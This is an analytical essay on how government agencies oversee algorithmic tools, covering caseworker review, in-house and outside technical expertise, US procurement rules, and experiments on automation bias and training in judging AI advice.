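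A study of a Dutch city illustrates how much a single caseworker's review can miss. The city's caseworkers use Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and recommends a decision. The city lists Avola on a public algorithm register, where it emphasises that the caseworker has the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) used the register, internal documents and sessions with eight people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil-society groups to map everyone who could catch a mistake. They then applied a method from aviation and energy safety that starts with a harm, such as wrongly denying someone benefits, and works out how each safeguard could fail to prevent it.

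In one scenario, a government database holds out-of-date information about an applicant, so Avola applies the rules correctly to the wrong facts. The caseworker accepts the result, perhaps because software that "implements the law" seems incapable of error, or because disagreeing would mean writing a justification for the quality assurance staff. The applicant complains, and the complaint goes back to the caseworker. Unless someone reviews the complaints together, nobody learns that the same fault has affected other people. The ombudsman can ask how the developers tested the software, but the city's impact assessment mentions "legal tests" without describing them.

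These scenarios are hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues did not observe any caseworker missing an error. Their most troubling evidence comes from the impact assessment, which they were allowed to read. It recorded that the city did not track error metrics. When asked about errors, the city had answered that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The vendor may have had better figures that were left out of the assessment. Still, the city had named the caseworker as the safeguard, apparently without knowing how often the caseworker would need to step in. Moving responsibility from the official to the agency doesn't help if the agency doesn't understand the tool either.

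### Averages and the case in hand

A critic can object that a tool's average accuracy doesn't show whether it is wrong about a particular claimant. An official can't use a 10% error rate to tell a claimant who left the country from one who cancelled the trip.

Evidence such as a payslip can show whether a tool's output is right about a particular claimant, which knowing how the tool works often can't. The agency can require staff to look for such evidence before they act, as the Home Office does when it tells officers to corroborate a face match. The official can then give the evidence as the reason for the decision, and the claimant can dispute it.

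The agency can also act on averages for particular kinds of case. In the earlier invented example, a rule sending the ten difficult cases straight to the official would produce the same 93 correct decisions, and the official wouldn't need to know why the rule exists.

This reply fails when there is nothing to check the output against. If an algorithm sets a disabled person's hours of home care, no record like a payslip will show that the number is wrong, so an official who has to defend it must know what went into it. In Arkansas, for example, an amputee was recorded as having no "foot problems". The reply also fails for a person whose circumstances are so unusual that no rule anticipated them.

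### Failures that nobody anticipated

A procedure protects only against the failures its designers anticipated. For example, HMRC staff were faithfully following one when they stopped child benefit for eligible families.

Supporters of the institutional view can fairly reply that HMRC broke their rules, since it changed the procedure after the pilot and never tested the new version. They would also point to continued benchmarking, which catches large new failures but can miss rare ones. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, a random sample of 865 claims has a 42% chance of containing no affected claim, and a single affected claim would probably look like an ordinary slip. Among 100,000 claims, the fault would still harm about 100 people. Those people and the staff who answer their calls would be the first to notice it.

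### Noticing and reporting

Someone on the front line must still notice when something seems wrong and report it to someone who can act on it. This takes much less knowledge than judging every output. A caseworker needs to know that a tool is involved, what it is for, which failures the agency already knows about and whom to tell about a new one. Specialists can then investigate whether, for example, three odd cases in a week are a coincidence.

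Even this modest requirement rules out the purest form of the institutional view. DWP's employees don't know when a model has referred a request, so they can't report that the model seems to be malfunctioning. Hiding the score may still be right, but DWP then needs another way to find strange referrals, such as regularly reviewing the cases that staff clear.

Caseworkers also have a reason not to report their disagreement with the tool if they must write a justification whenever they overrule it but not when they accept its output. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of both kinds of decision, which would remove this disincentive and produce useful data.

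Engstrom and Ho doubted that agencies would adopt benchmarking on their own, because they have little incentive to discover that a tool has gone wrong and some incentive to advertise its successes. They suggested that Congress or the president could require it, or that courts could treat decisions made with unbenchmarked tools as arbitrary. Outsiders would then need to see the results, but in the Dutch city, the public register had only the word "yes" beside each impact assessment.

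## In-house, shared or outside experts: the case for each

An agency can't take responsibility for a tool unless someone working for the agency understands it. That person could be an employee, a specialist borrowed from a shared government team, or an outside contractor. Supporters of these arrangements disagree about who should check what the vendor says, but hardly any of them want agencies to stop buying software or think only the vendor should know how it works.

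### The policy inside the product

The main argument for in-house staff is that software contains policy decisions, and an agency without technical staff will buy those decisions without noticing them. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) makes this argument in detail. Whoever designs a machine learning system has to choose what it predicts, which data it learns from, how it handles uncertainty, and whether it is worse to flag an honest person or miss a dishonest one. If an agency wrote such choices into a regulation, it would normally have to publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons. US law largely exempts purchases from those steps. Purchasing rules are meant to secure good prices, competition and fairness between bidders, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result.

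The tool in the earlier example screens 100,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent, and flags 900 frauds and 4,950 honest claims. If the vendor also offered a stricter setting that caught 70% of the fraud and flagged 1% of the honest claims, the tool would flag 700 frauds and 990 honest claims. The agency would miss 200 more frauds but flag 3,960 fewer honest claims. Engineering expertise alone isn't enough to decide which setting is better, yet the vendor makes that decision when it chooses the default.

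Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that Wisconsin courts used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Eric Loomis challenged its use in his sentencing all the way to the state's supreme court, but the courts never established how the tool took gender into account. The state said the tool compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that state officials had deliberated about this, and concluded that the officials had left the choice to the vendor. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could supply both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed.

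Language models come with defaults too. Carvao points out in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy* that an agency that changes vendors may also change what its system detects, downplays or misses. Sometimes an agency gets a feature it never chose, and it has probably not thought about how that feature could fail. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing and property agency, bought a facilities management platform to which the vendor had added a chatbot as a bonus, according to k4i's *Buy, Build, or Let the Vendor Decide*, which summarises a review of federal AI purchases.

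This shows that somebody in government has to recognise the policy choices in a product, but not that this person must work for the agency that buys it. Mulligan and Bamberger themselves propose a shared team.

### What agencies built for themselves

A better argument for in-house staff is that they have built AI tools before. *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, looked for AI in 142 federal departments, agencies and subagencies. Route Fifty's *Where to find AI in federal agencies* (2020) reports that the researchers found 157 uses in 64 of them. Agency staff had developed 53% of these uses, commercial contractors had developed about a third, and non-commercial partners such as academic labs had helped with about 13%.

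Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) conclude in the summary of *AI's Promise and Peril for the U.S. Government* that technical capacity "must come from within". They say in-house expertise produces tools that are better suited to complicated government tasks and more likely to comply with the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, is a plausible example. It used tools to look for insider trading and accounting fraud, and had to keep them up to date with what counts as wrongdoing, which its own staff know.

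But the 53% figure only counts projects, so it doesn't show that agencies would have done better to build the rest of their tools themselves. Only a third of the 157 uses were fully deployed, and the researchers rated just 12% as highly sophisticated. The figure also predates agencies' use of large language models, which hardly any agency could build for itself. Today the case for in-house staff has more to do with buying and checking tools than with writing them.

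Communications of the ACM's *As Government Outsources More IT, Highly Skilled In-House Technologists Are More Essential* makes that newer case. Its authors, who have worked with US state agencies, want governments to have enough technical staff to be "smart buyers". They describe a bug in the software that 29 states and the District of Columbia used for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The software checked eligibility by household, although the law required checking each person, and 500,000 people, mostly children, temporarily lost their cover. The authors argue that the bug was found late partly because agencies had nobody who could read the code or query the data.

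The skills needed can be fairly ordinary. During the pandemic, states had to match records from different programmes to find children who qualified for summer food benefits. Someone at a nonprofit coached agency staff to do this with software they already had. The work required some experience and a willingness to improvise, but not deep expertise.

Hiring experts into government has support across US politics. Pahlka (2024), who helped found the US Digital Service, told a Senate committee that government had treated digital technology as something to buy when it should have hired people who understood it. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, also recommends that the government hire experts who know which AI systems agencies need to procure.

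### The FTC's Office of Technology

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, set up an Office of Technology in February 2023. According to the National Law Review, the office had its own staff and budget under a chief technology officer. Its technologists were to help with investigations and law enforcement, advise on policy and research, and watch for new technologies. In principle, a lawyer could ask a colleague about a company's algorithm, and that colleague would be bound by the same confidentiality rules and could see the same evidence.

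Nextgov's *Help wanted* describes a joint statement by the FTC and 24 international partners on the need for technical capacity, along with promises from several US agencies to build more of it. In a report, the FTC argued that agencies need technologists for policy and enforcement as well as for building digital products.

The FTC's model only partly suits a benefits office, because the FTC's technologists mainly examine what companies do, whereas a benefits office needs people who will examine its own tools and report unwelcome findings to their employer. The current strength of the FTC's technology office is also uncertain. Digital Watch's *FTC names new technology chief as leadership shifts* reports that Jake Denton replaced Stephanie Nguyen as chief technology officer when Andrew Ferguson became chairman in 2025. By May of that year, according to Axios (2025), the FTC as a whole had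 lost staff, though far fewer than other agencies. An agency that copied the technology office would have to protect it from changes of leadership, because an in-house team can't easily protect itself.

### The rule on internal capacity

US policy has required agencies to keep some expertise of their own since 2011. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), known as Policy Letter 11-01, reserves some work for federal employees. This "inherently governmental" work includes sentencing people and deciding agency policy. The letter also defines "critical functions", which an agency needs in order to carry out its mission and stay in control of it. Contractors may perform these, but only if the agency keeps "sufficient internal capability". This means that the agency must:

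- have enough employees with the expertise to understand what it needs, formulate alternatives, manage the work and answer for it
- be able to continue critical operations if a contractor defaults, using its own staff, another contractor or both
- have the expertise to oversee its contractors

How many people this takes depends on the agency's mission, the complexity of the work, the expertise it already has and the damage a contractor's default would do. An agency that has become too dependent on contractors is supposed to draw up a plan to hire or train staff.

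This test is sensible and fairly modest when applied to a fraud model. The agency would need employees who could explain what the model is for, judge the vendor's work and keep paying benefits if the vendor went bankrupt. It wouldn't need to build the model or know every weight in it.

Another passage in the letter covers contractors' work in general but fits algorithmic tools even better. It says a contractor shouldn't do work so close to the final decision that it effectively pre-empts the official's judgement. A vendor's score that staff accept every time would arguably do that. The letter's remedy is to define the contractor's role carefully and have enough trained employees to evaluate the work independently. Agencies must also consider whether time pressure would keep those employees from doing so.

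It is unclear whether the letter still binds agencies. The Trump administration has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Schwabe's *FAR Council Issues Revisions to Parts 7, 24, and 44* dates the new Part 7, which covers planning purchases, to August 2025. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7* told its contracting officers to use it from February 2026. The new text in *FAR Overhaul* still bars agencies from contracting out inherently governmental work and requires them to keep effective control of their contracts, but it has no test of internal capability for critical functions and does not mention the 2011 letter. A contracting officer who follows only Part 7 could therefore hire a vendor to run a critical tool without checking whether anyone in the agency could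 oversee it.

### What one agency can afford

The main weakness of the in-house model is that many agencies are too small for it. TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI* gives the average number of AI uses that federal agencies reported in 2025. Suppose that testing and monitoring each one took a specialist six weeks a year, and that specialists worked 46 weeks a year:

| Size of agency | Average AI uses reported in 2025 | Specialists needed |
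|---|---|---|
| Large | 211 | About 28 |
| Midsize | 48 | About 6 |
| Small | 5 | About two-thirds of one |

The six-week figure is invented, and a meeting summariser needs far less testing than a fraud model. But the small agency's one part-time specialist would still have to know statistics, software and contracts, with no colleague to check the work or cover holidays. The large agency could employ several people in each field.

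Georgetown Law (2025) notes that larger agencies are increasingly building their own teams of technologists, while smaller ones may lack the capacity even if their work is critical. Current White House guidance leaves agencies to set up much of their own AI governance. The Federation of American Scientists expects this to be easier for well-funded agencies. Hiring is difficult for all agencies because federal hiring mechanisms "are not designed for a modern technical workforce" (Partnership for Public Service, *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies*, 2026).

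In-house experts can also be too invested in a tool to judge it impartially. A team that spent two years building a fraud model is unlikely to test it as rigorously as others would, and the team's manager may not want to report a failure to the minister who announced the model.

### Shared teams

Small agencies with too few tools to justify a team of their own could share specialists. Forty agencies with five tools each have 200 in total, about as many as one large agency, and could support a team between them. If several agencies use the same product, the team can also reuse much of what it learns.

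Mulligan and Bamberger took their model from two American teams. The US Digital Service, in the Executive Office of the President, brought in engineers and designers from outside government for temporary tours of service. 18F, a group within GSA, worked with agencies on particular projects, building software for them and teaching them how to hire and supervise vendors. Both teams also wrote guides and standards that agencies could use without their help. For algorithmic tools, Mulligan and Bamberger wanted the same combination of standard questions, written guidance and visiting experts who could help an agency apply them.

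The 2023 edition of GSA's *AI Guide for Government* was for senior officials who had to decide what to invest in and didn't need to be technically proficient. In 2025 GSA closed 18F but launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. A guide or a platform can reach every agency at little extra cost, but it takes a person to sit down with a benefits manager and work out why last month's referrals look odd.

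Shared teams have also been small for the work they might do. Foreign Policy for America's *The Government Can ‘Get It Right’ on AI* (2023) put the combined staff of the US Digital Service, 18F, GSA's AI Centers of Excellence and the Presidential Innovation Fellows at around 400. Many of them worked on websites and purchasing, not AI. According to the same article, the teams didn't always coordinate.

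Britain set up a central unit, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, in 2023. Its engineers build tools for use across government, such as Consult, which sorts replies to public consultations into themes. Because the developers also work for the government, departments that adopt Consult can ask how it works without being refused on grounds of trade secrecy. But the unit is then a supplier with a product to promote, so someone outside the unit should probably test it.

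The EU has created a pool of experts for the narrower purpose of helping national authorities enforce its AI Act. The European Commission selects scientists and other specialists who are independent of AI companies, and authorities may have to pay a fee for their help. The pool spares 27 countries from competing for the same few people who can examine an advanced model. A benefits office couldn't use it to choose a fraud tool, though, because it is for authorities that enforce the act. The act also requires those authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, so the pool supplements in-house expertise.

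In 2022, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a hub at a politically independent institution where British regulators could share knowledge, get training and draw on experts. Regulators would keep their own powers and knowledge of their industries. The proposal makes sense where one technology raises similar questions for several regulators, such as when a financial regulator and a privacy regulator both need to examine the same credit model.

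### Distance from the casework

Shared experts are most useful for questions that have the same answer everywhere. A central team can find out whether a transcription tool invents sentences, whether a vendor's contract allows testing and whether a model's latest update broke something. It can't find out centrally how often a flag is correct in a particular office, because that depends on the local fraud rate and on the tool's error rates, which may change with the claimants.

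Mulligan and Bamberger argue that outside technical help matters most where a tool takes over work that staff used to do by trained judgement, because the agency may have little technical capacity of its own. That seems right, but this is also where experts from outside the agency depend most on its staff. Much of what an experienced child protection worker knows isn't written down, so a central team can't read up on it before arriving.

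New York City's task force brought together officials and outside experts to propose a way of reviewing the city's automated systems. Two members testified in April 2019 that the city had not identified a single system for them. They had started to develop cards on which developers and operators would describe their systems, but said the city had made them abandon the idea. Mulligan and Bamberger suggest that agencies may find a body that examines algorithms in general more threatening, or less useful, than one that works in a single field with people who know that field. The task force was not a technical service like 18F, but such a service could also fail if agencies don't want to work with it.

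A shared team also has to ration its time. An agency may wait months for help while the team deals with a scandal elsewhere, then lose its adviser when the project ends. If the government closes the team, all the agencies that relied on it lose their experts at once.

### Contractors

Outside specialists can offer experience that no single agency has. A company that has installed fraud models in 20 states has probably seen more kinds of failure than any one of those states. It can also bring in a rare specialist for a few weeks, whereas an agency would struggle to hire that person and would have no work for them afterward. The vendor of a commercial language model has information about its training and testing that nobody else can fully reproduce.

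When the Office of Federal Procurement Policy consulted on its letter in 2010, about 240 people sent a form letter warning that it would discourage managers from taking full advantage of the private sector. About 30,000 sent a different form letter complaining of too much outsourcing, though the number of form letters mostly reflects how well each side organised. The Office did not fully side with either group. It replied that relying on contractors is not in itself a cause for concern, provided officials manage them properly and do the work that only government should do themselves.

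Contractors have a financial reason not to find serious faults in their own tools, since they may have to repair them at their own expense and could lose the contract. In one state, according to Communications of the ACM, staff suspected that a change to their Medicaid software had introduced errors, but they had only anecdotes and the vendor dismissed them. Researchers from outside the agency later found a widespread pattern that only a bug could explain. The case supports using experts who are independent of the vendor more than it supports using in-house staff.

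Hiring a second company to check the first helps only if the second neither hopes for work from the first nor sells a rival product. The recent overhaul of federal purchasing rules did not include a planned rule on such organisational conflicts of interest, and the Department of Commerce (2025) told its staff that later policy would deal with the issue.

Contractors also take knowledge with them when they leave. The article on in-house technologists gives a first-hand example. Researchers were helping a state agency study its online advertising for social services, which a marketing company ran. The name of a year-long campaign indicated one method of bidding for advertising space, but after several months of analysis the researchers learned that it had used a completely different one. Only one person at the company had known this, and nobody had written it down. If that person had resigned,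 the agency could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the campaign worked.

A good contract can reduce this danger by giving the agency its own data, proper documentation and a handover period, but an agency needs some in-house expertise to write one. The state agency had not known to ask for documentation because it employed nobody with a technical background.

The 2011 letter also mentions federally funded research and development centres, which fall between a contractor and a government laboratory. They generally may not compete with commercial firms for contracts, so they have less reason to recommend a product. Their long-term agreements with agencies also give them more time to learn how an agency works. They may do critical work under the supervision of officials, but not inherently governmental work.

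### Academics on loan

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits. An assignment can last up to two years and be extended for up to two more. A university can keep an academic on its payroll while the agency reimburses some or all of the salary, so the arrangement appeals to people who would not give up a professorship for a government job.

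A borrowed statistician would be well suited to designing a benchmarking scheme like the one Engstrom and Ho proposed, because they could work inside the agency, see confidential cases and talk to the staff who decide them. Federal ethics rules apply during the assignment. The ban in *FAR Overhaul* on contractors doing inherently governmental work expressly excludes personnel appointments, so an appointed academic may be able to do work that a consultant couldn't.

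The weakness of relying on academics is that they eventually leave. They may also prefer a publishable problem to a duller one that is harming claimants, and they may know a lot about models but nothing about housing benefit. The Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* similarly warns that data scientists may have little experience of the subject a model is about. An agency can reduce these risks by having a permanent employee work on the project from the start and run it afterwards. Without such an employee, nobody at the agency will be able to explain the work once the academics have left.

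### Independent auditors

An independent auditor neither builds the tool nor relies on it. The Knight Institute essay calls for "unbiased expert review" of whether a tool is technically sound and faithful to the policy it serves. It also calls for agencies to publish who developed a tool, who reviewed it and what conflicts of interest they had. This disclosure is useful because "independent" can mean several things. An auditor chosen and paid by the vendor has an incentive to be lenient, and so does one paid by the agency if the agency has already announced the tool.

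A serious review of an algorithmic tool requires detailed records of how it was built, which a vendor's brochure and demonstration don't provide. Pennsylvania told its Commission on Sentencing to create a tool for predicting reoffending. According to Mulligan and Bamberger, the commission did its own research, held workshops with academics, paid for outside research and then asked the Urban Institute, a research organisation, for an independent evaluation. In April 2018 the commission's staff gave the institute complete files on how they had built the tool, including the data and the code.

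Even a good audit describes a tool only as it was when tested. A vendor may update the model the following week, or the agency may change its procedure, as HMRC did. Auditors also can't make an agency act on their findings. The National Physical Laboratory could measure how often the police face-matching software made errors, but police chiefs still chose the threshold.

### Who should do which job

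Most real arrangements combine in-house, shared and outside experts. Mulligan and Bamberger described an unusually careful example in 2019, the US system for allocating donated organs. A nonprofit contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing, supplied the algorithms. Specialist committees examined the evidence for each organ and developed the policies behind the algorithms. About half of the national network's board were transplant surgeons or physicians. Proposed policies went to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who had to publish the significant ones and approve them before they became enforceable. The public could look up the factors the algorithms used and their weights. This process takes a lot of people and time, which is easier to justify for allocating kidneys than for sorting emails.

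The arguments above imply roughly the following choices for operating a tool, deciding what to do with its output, testing it and buying it.

| Job | Defenders of in-house staff | Defenders of shared teams | Defenders of outside specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | Agency staff | Agency staff, with central training and guides | Agency staff, or the vendor's for technical running |
| Decide | Agency officials | Agency officials | Agency officials |
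| Test | The agency's own analysts | The shared team, using the agency's cases | An independent auditor or borrowed academic |
| Buy | Agency officials and the agency's technologists | Agency officials with central advisers and contracts | Agency officials with hired advisers |

Almost no one disputes that government staff should make the decisions. US purchasing rules treat most adjudication and agency policymaking as inherently governmental, and someone has to answer to the person affected. There is nearly as much agreement that staff should operate a tool themselves when that involves judgement about a case, as it does in a police face search. A contractor can still keep the servers running, because that work doesn't involve deciding which faces resemble each other.

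Buying is harder. *FAR Overhaul* requires an agency to establish that neither it nor another federal agency has enough people who can evaluate bids before it advertises for outside help. This puts the agency's own staff first, other agencies next and contractors last. PubK reports that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy has also directed agencies to use government-wide contracts for commercial products instead of maintaining their own. A shared contract could include strong testing rights that a small agency would never have negotiated. But the agency can still buy the wrong tool under such a contract, and only somebody who knows its work can tell the central buyers what it needs.

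The main disagreement is about testing, where the staff time required may matter more than the principle. An outside statistician could design a test of one error rate in a few weeks, but someone must still establish the correct answers for the 865 cases from the earlier calculation, to compare with the tool's. If each case took an hour to check, this would take an experienced caseworker about half a year, and a shared team or auditor could do little of that work for the agency. It therefore usually makes sense for specialists from outside the agency to design the test and analyse the results, while the agency's own staff establish the correct answers. A large agency can afford to employ the specialists too, but it should keep them separate from the team that built or chose the tool.

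A small agency can do without its own statistician, but it needs an employee who knows what the tool is for, can follow a test report and has the authority to switch the tool off. That employee must still be at the agency when the vendor updates the tool the following year.

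## Does training make people better at judging outputs?

Anyone who wants officials to understand a tool assumes that learning about it will help them tell its good outputs from its bad ones. People who would rather rely on tested procedures also need this to be partly true, since staff still have to learn when to send a flag back. Green doubted it in 2021, and later experiments haven't settled the question. Trained people still follow a lot of bad advice. It is much harder to say whether they follow less of it than they would have without training, because researchers have rarely trained a random half of a group and then counted the errors each half caught.

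### Is a little knowledge worse than none?

In the largest relevant experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each plane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants judged ten more planes, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Whether the recommendation was right was random.

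Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, with two quiz questions and a survey about coding, using AI products and hearing about AI. They estimate that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, those with more background 25% of the time, and those with the most 16% of the time. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

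Nobody took a course in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether a one-hour course would move an agency's staff from the bottom of the curve to the peak, which would be a bad result. People with a middling background already had it when they arrived, and they may have differed from the others in ways the survey missed. Few participants had extensive backgrounds. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest score was about 0.9, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

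Changing an answer to follow the AI's advice isn't necessarily a mistake. The participants got only 53% of the practice planes right, and the advice was right half the time, so following it would have helped about as often as it hurt. The extra switching among people with a little AI knowledge may have made almost no difference to their accuracy. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changed answers that were improvements rose with AI background, from about half to nearly 70%. So people with a little knowledge deferred to the AI slightly more than people with none, but the experiment doesn't show that they judged its advice any worse.

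To find out how well people judge advice, a study has to measure separately how often they accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did this with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. A richer presentation of the advice made participants more likely to accept it, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. They accepted 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% for a plain version, and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%.

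Most of the advice was right, so following it generally improved results. The second group responded correctly to about 67% of the advice and the first to about 62%, and both would have done better by accepting all of it. A training course could easily have the opposite effect by making staff more suspicious, so that they caught more errors but also overruled more good outputs. An evaluation that counted only the errors they caught would make the course look successful.

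### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point, where all students learn something about AI and military decision-making. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They examined what happened when the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer in the easier rounds, where participants could check the plane against a guide.

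| Share of all disagreements with the AI | Cadets | Similar members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

This is some of the most encouraging evidence for training, because the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often without rejecting more good advice. But both groups failed to use a great deal of good advice.

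West Point selects its cadets, so they may have differed from the public before they had any training. They were much better at the task itself, getting 77% of the practice planes right compared with 52% for the public. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and for AI background, age, sex and attitudes to AI, and the cadets still did better. But in the same analysis, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so the kind of AI knowledge that the survey measured doesn't seem to be what protected the cadets.

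The difference could have come from the cadets' military training, or from a habit of sticking to decisions, since they changed their answers less often whatever the advice. Timing may also have mattered, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, by which time many more people had seen a chatbot make things up. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education helped but accept that they can't prove it.

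### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, ran three experiments in the Netherlands on a task closer to ordinary government work. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, and the researchers concluded there was no evidence of automation bias. This narrow test could miss overreliance on algorithms, because people may rely too much on experts as well.

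The second experiment gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, was about as strong with human advice as with algorithmic advice.

In their third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of civil servants who hadn't heard about the scandal. If they are right, people can learn to resist a specific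 failure from a vivid example of it, which is mildly encouraging for training.

Selective adherence would be easy to miss in a course on AI. An official could learn that a fraud model is often wrong and become sceptical of it, yet still accept the flags that match a prejudice. The official's overall rate of overruling the tool might look reasonable. To detect the problem, the agency would have to compare how often staff overrule the tool for different groups of claimants, and how often they are right to do so.

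### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The researchers left ChatGPT's diagnoses unaltered for half the doctors and inserted serious errors into three of the six for the other half.

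*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received error-free advice from a language model with physicians whose advice contained errors in three of six cases. Across all six cases, the first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points.

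So 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. But the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done far worse or just as well. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, can't show this either, because all of its doctors were trained too.

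The trial also probably overstates automation bias because it had no group working unaided. Both groups had ChatGPT, as planned in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*. Some doctors in the second group may have been going to make the wrong diagnosis anyway, and simply lacked the correct advice that kept doctors in the first group from doing the same. Such help can be considerable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% when they could consult a language model.

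These results are most relevant to government where a qualified person reviews generated text, such as a social worker reading a draft assessment. The doctors knew their subject, had the facts and could spend more than twelve minutes on each case. A benefits officer with only a risk score and a long queue has much less information and time, so the results may be optimistic for that kind of work. A caseworker checking the summary of a meeting they attended may be better placed than the doctors were.

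Real tools also have different error rates from the doctors' version of ChatGPT, which was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a tool is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An official who has read 50 good summaries in a row may be less alert to a bad one than these doctors were. In the fraud example at the start, most of the flags were wrong, so staff would often be reminded that the tool makes mistakes.

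### Knowledge of the subject

An agency could instead spend the training day on benefit law. Experts resist bad advice better than novices, but not nearly well enough to be the only safeguard.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

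*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that expertise gave a smaller advantage in education. Tutors and members of the public made tutoring decisions with an AI label to help them. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%. When participants received only the AI's written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. One experiment can't establish that fluent explanations cancel out expertise, but an agency that gives its staff explanations along with scores should check for this effect.

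These comparisons have the same weakness as the West Point study, because researchers can't randomly assign people 20 years of experience. They also don't show what a one-day refresher would achieve. Still, experience made a bigger difference for the radiologists than any that researchers could attribute to knowledge of AI in the aircraft experiments.

### Telling staff how often a tool is wrong

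Instead of a general course, an agency could give staff a few facts about the tool they use. The closest test is a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. As before, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw two extra pieces of information:

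- ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions
- an accuracy rating for the recommendation in front of them, with a traffic light, which the researchers calculated using three language models from different families

The doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a worthwhile but uncertain gain.

The trial can't separate the effects of the two pieces of information, but the traffic light probably accounted for most of the combined effect. The benchmark figure was the same for all six cases, so it could make a doctor more careful in general but couldn't show which three recommendations were bad. If the traffic light did have the larger effect, the trial is better evidence for building warnings into a tool than for teaching staff its error rate. An agency could build such warnings, but it would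 need to find out how often the checking models make the same mistake as the tool.

The aircraft experiments gave participants much vaguer information. In some rounds, participants read that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time in the first case and 4.6% in the second. The young members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

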